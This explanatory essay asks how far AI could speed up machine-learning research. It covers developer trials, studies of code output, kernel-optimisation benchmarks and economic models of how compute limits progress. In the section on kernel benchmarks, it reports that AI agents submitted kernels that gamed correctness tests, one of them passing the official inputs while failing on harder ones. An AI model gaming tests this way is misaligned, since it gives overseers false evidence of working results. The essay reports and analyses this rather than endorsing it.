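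Jobs took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large savings. The programmers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to doubt the self-reported gains of 2026.

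The slowdown is weak evidence about how later AI would affect programming, or how AI affects research. Becker and colleagues chose people who knew their code unusually well and projects with very strict standards. Under those conditions, an AI has little to add and can easily make mistakes. A researcher trying out a new idea, however, often starts with a small program that nobody knows well yet.

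METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

The second trial probably missed much of the benefit of AI. Some people refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Such choices had also affected the first trial to some degree, and in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant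 says he held back important or daunting tasks for the same reason. METR thinks that its new estimates are probably lower bounds and that programmers in early 2026 were likely gaining more from AI than a year before, but it regards the data as very weak evidence of how much more.

### From pull requests to releases

Studies of ordinary software companies and public projects cover many more people than these trials. They are only a proxy for machine learning research, which produces findings rather than programs for customers, but they let researchers follow extra code through the later stages of work.

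*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) within twelve months. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

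Part of that rise might have happened without AI. The tools weren't assigned at random, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used other developers' output in the same months to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. Developers who were already becoming more productive may also have used AI more, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

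The extra pull requests seem to reflect real work rather than an attempt to game the target, since the median one nearly doubled in size. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated review filled the gap, as the share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68% and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, though slower damage could still appear later. Anthropic has also found human review to be a bottleneck.

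Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Writing a new experiment is probably like working on newer code, while changing the large training system that a laboratory has built up over years is more like working on older code. If so, AI would speed up trying an idea more than adding a successful one to the next big model.

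Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the losses further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They compared how the two changed over the following weeks. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

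| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The 2.8-fold increase is the 180% rise in coding activity that people often quote from this work, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

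They explain the losses by the need for human effort at each later stage. Their estimate depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. They put it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it. For illustration, suppose that a single stage combines the two with equal weight, and let A be the amount of AI output and H the amount of human effort, each compared with its starting level. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is:

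output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If H stays at 1 and A rises to 2.8, output rises by about 24%. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. The Cobb-Douglas formula that METR used for coding and other research work has an elasticity of 1. With equal weights, it gives a 67% gain for the same rise in A, and the possible gain has no upper limit. Small differences in how well code can replace other work therefore affect output more than large differences in how much code AI writes.

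The estimate of 0.25 relies on the assumption that human bottlenecks cause the losses. Some of the extra code may be worth less, since AI can write many lines where a person would write few. Demirer and colleagues had little direct information about the code's quality. People also chose when to adopt the tools, although matching them with similarly active developers removes some of the resulting bias.

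A research experiment does not need customers or a release, and often only one person needs its code for a few days, so it skips some of the stages that reduced the gains on GitHub. But a researcher still has to decide whether the result is right and what to try next, and the experiment, unlike most changes to an app, has to wait for chips. The fall from 180% to 30% is good evidence that gains in coding can shrink greatly before they reach finished work, but we cannot infer from it how much they would shrink in machine learning.

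## What automated compute-efficiency work changes in research

When experiments have to wait for chips, researchers can shorten the wait by using the chips more efficiently, designing experiments that need less computation, and improving training methods, but not by writing code faster. AI that does this work can also reduce the computation it needs to run. These savings multiply. For example, a laboratory whose code runs 1.5 times as fast and whose experiments need half as much computation can run three times as many experiments on the same chips. How much AI could speed up research this way depends on how far each saving can go.

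### Faster code on the same chips

Every chip has a peak rate of arithmetic, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves. The rest of the time, processors wait for data from memory, for other chips, or for somebody to restart a failed job. A cluster at 40% utilisation could do at most 2.5 times as much computation (1 divided by 0.4), and only if engineers removed every delay. Raising utilisation to 60% would give 1.5 times as much. More AI labour can bring a laboratory closer to the limit, but engineers can get past it only by changing the calculation, for example by using less precise numbers, which many chips process faster. Somebody then has to check that the model still learns as well.

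Much of this work is rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI agent that does this and related jobs. The agent uses language models to propose programs, runs and scores them with automatic tests, and bases new proposals on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds results from companies that used the agent through Google's cloud service.

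| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources recovered |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used by Google's Gemini models | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| A version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster |
| One of the largest language-type models at Klarna, a payments company | Training twice as fast |
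| Models of forces between atoms at Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | Training and use both about four times as fast |

In the Gemini result, making a kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's own running time by about 19%, so the kernel probably took up about a twentieth of training time. By Amdahl's law, even an instant kernel would have saved only about 5%. To make the whole run 23% faster, engineers would have to speed up every part of it by that much. AI makes this more practical by cutting the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, according to Google DeepMind.

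Klarna and Schrödinger gained far more than Google did. Their code probably left more room for improvement, since Google spends so much on training Gemini that it has good reason to tune every part. Google DeepMind does not describe the starting code, though, and it chose which results to publish.

### Kernel benchmarks and false speed-ups

A speed-up depends on the code you start from, so it can be a poor measure of how good the final code is. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, therefore compared kernels with the limit of the hardware. They took 235 operations from 124 AI models. For each one, they calculated the least time an NVIDIA B200 chip could take, given the arithmetic it must do and the data it must move. If B is the time of a baseline program, L the hardware limit and T the time of the new kernel, the score is:

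score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. NVIDIA's own AI agent had a median score of 0.732. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, a kernel with that score takes about 4.3 milliseconds, which removes nearly two thirds of the 9 avoidable milliseconds.

By November 2026, a system from Amazon led three of the benchmark's four public rankings. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how over a thousand agents running Claude Opus 5.5 searched for faster kernels in parallel. The agents started from a plain definition of each operation and built on one another's earlier attempts. On 209 problems, their kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline.

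The remaining gains are much smaller, because a perfect kernel would be only about 2.5 to 4 times as fast as the Amazon kernels. On two of the rankings, the Amazon kernels were 4.0 and 3.6 times as fast as the baseline, and a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast. On the third, which covers low-precision arithmetic, they were 9.2 times as fast, and a perfect kernel would be about 38 times as fast. The search's gains also slowed quickly, with the first 15% of its running time producing between 73% and 85% of the rise in average scores on each set of problems.

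The 4.4-fold gain is consistent with the 2.5-fold ceiling in the cluster example because the benchmark gives every operation equal weight, including many for which nobody had yet written code that uses the newest chip features. A large training run, by contrast, usually spends much of its time on big matrix multiplications, which engineers have already tuned heavily.

The choice of baseline also greatly changes the measured speedup. Qu and colleagues found their kernels 11.2 times as fast as the output of torch.compile, a standard tool that speeds up machine learning code automatically. In the official timing, the same kernels were about 4.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. Part of the difference arose because Amazon ran its own chips at a higher clock speed, but most of it arose because torch.compile's code was only about half as fast as NVIDIA's baseline.

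Some reported speed-ups are not real. A wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions as attempts to game the test. They removed problems whose ambiguous definitions had let the agent score well without writing a faster kernel. Qu and colleagues caught similar tricks during their search and added checks against them. In another case, their fastest kernel for one problem gave correct answers on all the official inputs but failed on harsher ones because its numbers grew too large for their format. They replaced that kernel, which was 1.6 times as fast as the baseline, with a sound one that was then only half as fast as the baseline.

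People can't easily do this checking by reading the code, because the median Amazon kernel was about 7,000 lines long and the agents wrote kernels faster than anyone could audit them. The system therefore relied on running and timing each kernel, and Qu and colleagues concluded that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did. One repair to the software around the agents increased the number of kernels tested per hour by a factor of 3.6. So even in kernel writing, which suits AI about as well as any part of research, extra labour soon has to wait for tests on real chips.

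### Cheaper experiments

Researchers can also save computation by learning more from each run. The simplest way is to test an idea on a smaller model, since a test at a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the computation.

Early stopping is another way to save compute. Suppose a researcher wants to compare sixteen variants of a method, and a full run of each uses one unit of compute. Instead of using sixteen units to finish them all, the researcher could run all sixteen for an eighth of a full run, continue the best four to the halfway point, and finish only the best one. This takes four units. The risk is that the first round will eliminate a variant that learns slowly early on but would have ended up best.

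Scaling laws help with the choice of a method for a large model. A researcher trains models of several small sizes, measures the loss (the error in a model's predictions) and fits a curve such as:

loss = E + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are estimated from the small runs. Suppose an old method has an avoidable loss of 1.0 with one unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts this by 20%. A new method starts at 1.2, but each tenfold increase cuts it by 30%. The new method does worse in tests with one unit and with ten. But if the curves hold, it does better in a full run of 1,000 units, where its avoidable loss is about 0.41 and the old method's is about 0.51. The two small tests of each method use only about 1% of the compute of a full run. However, the curves may not hold that far, especially for innovations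 that help only at large scale.

Researchers used all these techniques before AI could help. But somebody has to plan the extra runs, watch them and analyse the results, and a busy researcher may find it easier to use more compute. An AI can watch every run around the clock and stop the hopeless ones. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that researchers with enough compute can make up for a faulty implementation or badly chosen settings by running many versions. Careful work that gets the first version right saves that compute. He expected AI to become good at finding bugs in training code, because people can usually demonstrate such bugs without a large run. As in 2024, he imagined full training runs mainly on small models, this time about the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model), plus a few experiments at full size.

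#### Karpathy's 700 experiments

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried a small version of this in early 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on training a small language model. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained the model for a short fixed time and checked a single score. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model. According to adlrocha's personal newsletter, *Auto-research*, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

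The 11% is good evidence that an agent can find real savings with tests that use little compute, because the changes still worked on a larger model and Karpathy had already optimised the code. But some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile". This often happens when someone tests hundreds of changes against the same score. If 700 useless changes each had a 1% chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass.

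One good choice can also help more than many small adjustments. Shortly before the agent's improvements, switching to a different set of training text had cut the same time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

Critics told Karpathy that companies had for years used automated searches to find better model designs and settings. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up online. He also expected every leading laboratory to adopt the approach, with agents tuning small models and moving the most promising ideas to larger ones. He admitted that this would be much more complex at scale. His agent worked with only 630 lines of code, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory uses to train its models.

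### Training methods that need less compute

A chip's peak speed doesn't limit how much computation a better training method can save. Nobody knows the minimum computation a given capability requires, and researchers have been reducing the amount they use for years. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. Some of that came from cheaper and faster chips rather than better methods and data. Better utilisation could not have produced most of the fall, because a cluster that began at 40% utilisation could improve by at most 2.5 times.

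The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Each new record builds on the one before. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) used these records to test AI agents on this kind of work. Agents received the code for one record and had to match the speed of the next. Even with detailed explanations of the changes, agents built on leading models of the time, such as o3-mini and R1, had trouble matching the human solutions.

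Later work trains agents on the contest. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, to train an agent to propose changes. A separate AI model writes the code. With the same time budget, the agent reached a lower loss than one trained by a more standard form of reinforcement learning. One of its edits combined a new kernel, code compiled to run faster, and a gentler start to training. The comparison shows that the new training method works better than the more standard one, but not that either agent can beat the best human records.

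#### How fast training gets cheaper

Epoch AI collects published estimates of how quickly software reduces the compute needed for a given capability, and they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess of tenfold a year is one person's judgement.

One estimation method tracks the least compute with which any model has reached a chosen level of performance. Few models reach each level with a known amount of compute, so a single unusual model can completely change the result, and some of these estimates have come out at 30,000 times a year. Another method fits a statistical formula that relates compute, performance and release date. One paper that used this method, whose author also wrote the Epoch AI essay, assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either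 direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Most estimates also miss improvements in the later stages of training, where companies now teach models to reason, because companies publish too little about the compute they use there.

Two narrower comparisons give figures lower than ten. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply about 2.2 times a year for models of roughly GPT-3's scale, though they leave out gains from better data. Greenblatt gave a rougher estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said he thought a company using GPT-3's training compute today could produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4.

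How much automation could achieve depends heavily on where in this range the normal rate of software progress falls. If software normally halves the required compute each year, doubling the speed of progress would bring a fourfold gain in a year instead of a twofold one. If the normal gain is tenfold, the same doubling would bring a hundredfold gain. However, some of the measured gain may come from companies training larger models, so more labour would not necessarily speed up all of it.

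Some of the savings also depend on already having a better model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the performance of an older model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Distillation is therefore much more useful for helping a laboratory catch up or make cheaper copies of its best model than for creating a more capable one.

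### Cheaper AI workers

If AI does the research labour, its running costs become part of the research budget. Faster kernels also reduce these costs. Twenty-six of the problems in SOL-ExecBench come from systems that run finished language models, and a perfect kernel for these would be about 29 times as fast as the baseline. Distillation helps by producing a smaller model, which needs less arithmetic for every word. DistilBERT, for example, has 40% fewer parameters than BERT. A laboratory can save more by choosing the right model for each job. AlphaEvolve uses a fast, cheap model to explore many ideas and a stronger one for the harder suggestions.

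The benefit of making AI workers more compute-efficient depends on how much of a laboratory's research compute they use. If they use 1%, halving the compute they need frees only 0.5% of the total for experiments. If they use half, it frees a quarter of the total, so the laboratory can run 50% more experiments. The workers' share is likely to grow if they think at length about each experiment to avoid wasted runs. Reducing the compute needed for that thinking then makes it worthwhile to plan and check even small experiments carefully.

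A laboratory could instead use the savings to run more AI workers. But in work such as kernel writing, extra workers add little once workers are waiting for tests. Faster models would help more with a long debugging job in which every step depends on the last, because they shorten each step as well as reducing its cost.

### A 52-fold speed-up on one test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task at release, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

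This is a large improvement in less than a year on an unchanged task. The comparison with a person suggests that AI now does this work much better than an expert can in a working day, though Anthropic does not say how far an expert would get in a week or a month. It warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

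If Claude achieved the 52-fold speedup by running the same calculation more efficiently on the chip, the original code used at most about 2% of the chip's peak (1/52). If Claude also found a calculation that needed less compute and still passed the checks, the original utilisation could have been higher. Either way, a large training run at 40% utilisation has no room for a speedup that large. A leading company has already paid specialists to remove the obvious waste. This fits Greenblatt's trial on a well-optimised research task, where agents made little progress.

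Small experiments may benefit more. Researchers often write slow code for a test they will run only a few times, because tuning it would take longer than it saves. An AI that tunes it in minutes greatly reduces the compute these experiments need. But they may use only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Suppose they use 10%, and AI cuts the compute each one needs by a factor of 52. The laboratory could then do about 11% more research on the same chips, with the same mix of experiments. To gain much more, it would have to shift more of its research to small experiments.

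Large training runs have problems that don't appear in small tests. A large run spreads the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results and keep going when some of them fail. Some ways of keeping the chips busy also affect learning. Redwood Research gives the example of asynchrony, in which parts of the system continue without waiting for the latest results from the others. This saves time but may make the trained model worse, and a short test on a few chips may not show by how much.

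Testing such a change properly can use more compute than the change saves. If a new kernel should shorten a training run by 1%, but a convincing test uses 2% of the run's compute, the test is worthwhile only if the laboratory can reuse the kernel in later runs. Small savings are also hard to detect because two runs of the same code can differ slightly by chance, so the test may have to be repeated. Anthropic's task did not limit how many times Claude could change the code and time it.

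Companies can test more changes at full size by training smaller models than their chips allow, because each run finishes sooner. They give up some performance in the next model to learn faster. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said he thought companies were already doing this to some extent. As evidence, he noted that the price per token of leading models had not risen as much since GPT-4 as people might have expected. He thought disappointing results from some very large training runs had also held back model size.

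## How far limited experiment compute caps the speed-up

If AI made research labour nearly free but a laboratory got no new chips, research would speed up at first, because researchers would plan experiments better and have the code ready sooner. Before long, the laboratory would have more good experiments waiting than it could run. How much faster research gets before then depends on how well extra labour can make up for the lack of extra compute.

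### A formula with a ceiling

Most people who argue about this use the same formula, which economists developed for factories and whole economies:

research output = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and research output is the speed at which AI software improves. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight α is the importance of compute at that starting point. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute helps as much as 1% more labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

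When ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with unlimited labour the formula reduces to α^(1/ρ) × K. If compute stays at 1, the speed-up therefore can't exceed α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5, this cap is about 6 for ρ = −0.4 (0.5^(−2.5)) and 32 for ρ = −0.2 (0.5^(−5)). The table shows how the speed-up approaches these caps when α is 0.5 and compute doesn't change.

| ρ | Elasticity | Labour × 3 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
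|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

For automated implementation alone, the exact value of ρ matters less than the debate about it suggests. If faster coding triples the labour input, research goes 1.6 to 1.7 times faster for any ρ between −0.4 and 0. Even a tenfold rise in labour makes it only 2.4 to 3.2 times faster. The choice of ρ makes a large difference when labour grows a thousandfold, which would take AI that does nearly all of the research. Most of the table counts against the claim of a thirtyfold speed-up, which would take 900 times as much labour at ρ = 0 and nearly three billion times as much at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4, no amount of labour would be enough.

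The cap also depends heavily on the weight α. With α at 0.5, the cap is 6 for ρ = −0.4 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. These caps fall to 2.8 and 7.6 if α is two thirds, and rise to 16 and 243 if it is one third. Tom Davidson, who applied this formula to AI research for Forethought, treats α as less important and sets it at 0.5. He weights the two inputs equally because AI companies pay very high salaries for good researchers while those researchers ask for more chips, so both inputs must still be valuable. That rules out an α near 0 or 1, but it doesn't narrow down the values in between very much.

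Compute-efficiency work raises the cap, because the cap is proportional to K. If it gets 2.5 times as much computation from the same chips, a cap of 5.7 becomes about 14. A cluster at 40% utilisation could gain at most this factor of 2.5 from keeping its chips busy, so any further rise would have to come from experiments that need less computation. If each experiment also needed half as much, the cap would be about 28. A laboratory close to its cap would therefore gain much more from AI that saves compute than from AI that writes experiments faster.

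But the savings raise the cap only if they apply to the experiments that progress depends on. Suppose AI cuts the compute needed for small experiments by a factor of fifty, but for large ones by only 10%. If progress depends on the large ones, the effective K is about 1.1, and the cap barely rises. Much of the dispute about compute is over which experiments progress depends on.

### Epoch AI's case for a low cap

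Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that software progress needs both thought and experimental data, and that neither can easily replace the other. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this match as a sign that experiments are important for progress, but accepts that it doesn't show whether they are hard to replace.

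One estimate from outside machine learning comes from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who in 2014 put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI thinks an elasticity that low would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. It doesn't show the calculation, but Davidson reconstructs it by rounding ρ, the substitution parameter, to −0.4, which caps the speed-up at about sixfold.

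Epoch AI also notes that programmers have been automating research for decades, first with specialised code libraries and then with AI coding tools. Neither dramatically accelerated science. This is some evidence about the effect of faster implementation, since each library removed work researchers used to do by hand. It is weaker evidence that compute limits research, because the remaining human work could equally have held research back. Epoch AI has a similar reservation and says it knows of no good estimate of how easily labour can replace experiments in AI research. It considers a software intelligence explosion unlikely by default but doesn't rule one out.

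### Davidson's replies

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at a factor of somewhere between 2 and 100. He gives several reasons for not applying these estimates directly to AI research. They are hard to get right even for factories. They also usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

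The estimates also tend to cover short periods. If a factory hires more workers this year, they have to share the machines it already owns. Over decades, firms invent ways of working that suit the new ratio of workers to machines, and ρ looks closer to 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. A laboratory that had automated only implementation would adapt more slowly, since people would still decide how to reorganise it.

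Another problem is that the economic data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. This is a good reason to expect more from fully automated research than from extra staff of ordinary ability. The survey is less relevant when AI only writes the code, though faster coding is still a gain in speed that the economic data don't cover.

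Davidson also argues that a laboratory with abundant labour could run smaller tests, stop bad ones early, design better ones and improve every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. The laboratory could also turn to work that needs little compute, such as building better software around a finished model. Davidson suggests that one productive route may be enough. The formula, by contrast, assumes that research stops when either input runs out.

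Davidson estimates the cap on the speed-up first and works backwards to ρ, instead of measuring ρ directly. From conversations with researchers and his own thinking about these options, he finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which gives him a ρ between −0.2 and 0. A sceptic who expects a cap of five can use the same formula to get a much lower ρ, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

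His conclusion is closer to Epoch AI's than one might expect from the argument. He thinks limited compute would probably not slow progress much while labour rises ten- to a thousandfold, but could well do so after that. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay gives about a 15% chance of software progress of the same size.

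### Whether past growth in compute refutes the formula

The formula applies to compute and labour in the same way, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed staff. Greenblatt and Lifland think this conflicts with history. By 2025, AI research used more than ten million times as much compute as in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current wave of research. Labour grew far less. If compute and labour are poor substitutes for each other, one of them should have become nearly useless over that period.

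Suppose ρ is −0.4 in the formula, labour grew a thousandfold over those years, and both inputs have equal weight today. Then compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1.5%. If the inputs had equal weight in 2012 instead, doubling compute today would add only about 1.5%, and AI companies would be foolish to keep spending more on chips. Neither result is believable. If a shortage of either input could so easily hold back progress, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to have stayed useful while growing at such different rates.

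Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, and it made him more confident that ρ in that formula must be above −0.2. But he also described a version that avoids the objection, in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests large enough to be informative about the company's biggest model. If each test uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a company can run 100 × (experiment compute ÷ compute for the largest run) tests. That number has probably not grown much since 2012, because companies enlarged their largest runs about as fast as their total compute, or faster. This version also explains why companies keep buying chips, since they need many more each year just to run the same number of tests.

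Davidson gave a reason in his original argument to doubt that these tests limit progress. He thinks the world can now run far fewer of them than ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed. But the leading companies may still be running as many as before, so this evidence is not decisive. A company that raises the cost of its largest run from $1 million to $100 million can still spend $50 million on 500 tests, each a thousandth the size of that run.

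A company could also run more near-frontier tests by shrinking its largest training run. If that run were a thousand times smaller, each test would shrink in proportion, and the company could do a thousand times as many. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year, it would take three years of progress to offset the smaller run. If research then went ten times faster, the company would make up the loss in about four months. The plan would fail if the improvements stopped working when the company returned to large models.

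Better methods have a similar effect, because they reduce the compute needed to match what were once the largest models. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a future company that can train a model about as good as GPT-4 in a week on roughly 100 high-end chips. If the company had ten million such chips and used a tenth of them this way, it could complete more than half a million of these runs a year. Whether that would remove the bottleneck depends on how much researchers can learn about the next model from so many tests on models like GPT-4.

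### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies bought. They compiled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Their method relies on prices. Compute became much cheaper over the period while wages didn't, so companies had a reason to use more compute for each employee. The size of their response shows how readily they swap one for the other. In the basic version, the equation is:

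ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, so when wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. An elasticity above 1 means no cap exists, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments and estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all. The results differ because a unit of computation got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive, since the size of the largest models rose faster than the price of chips fell. Companies spent a growing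 share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that they readily substituted it for labour, but if experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that they couldn't use labour instead.

The evidence for the low estimate is particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. The equation fits the data almost perfectly, but much of the fit arises because the assumption puts the same training-compute figure on both sides of the equation.

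The other data also involve guesswork. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, such as salespeople. Company accounts gave reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years, but the rest came from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. One critic calculated that the method implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2023 and 2024 together, but the company reportedly spent around $1 billion in 2024 alone. Nobody knows whether this kind of error is equally large every year, in which case it would do no harm.

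The gap between the two versions remained in every check Whitfill and Wu ran. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ in the basic version fell to 0.89. The margin of error includes 1, but an estimate below 1 doesn't quite support their description of the basic version as always showing that compute and labour are substitutes. With α = 0.5, that estimate would still allow a cap above 300. The basic version therefore gives little support for a low cap, and the near-frontier version supports one only if its main assumption is roughly right. Neither version covers faster or more capable workers, since both treat all labour as the same.

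### What five researchers expected

Forethought also asked its five interviewees how fast AI as a whole would progress with the 30 fast copies of each employee, which amount to 900 times the usual labour. In this scenario, compute for research kept growing at its usual pace, and the copies ran on separate chips. Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said compute was already the bottleneck, because experiments were waiting in a queue.

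They disagreed widely about what would follow. The table gives their estimates for overall AI progress and for two ways of saving compute. The savings apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No experiment has a bug | Every test at the smallest useful scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | about 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | more than from removing bugs |
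| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

The second column contains ranges mostly because the researchers expected different speed-ups over shorter and longer periods. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth only about three times faster. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods.

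With 900 times the labour and equal weights, the formula gives a speed-up of about 3 for ρ = −0.6, 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 20 for ρ = −0.07. The interviews are therefore consistent with almost any disputed value of ρ. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers were estimating overall progress, which comes partly from new chips rather than research.

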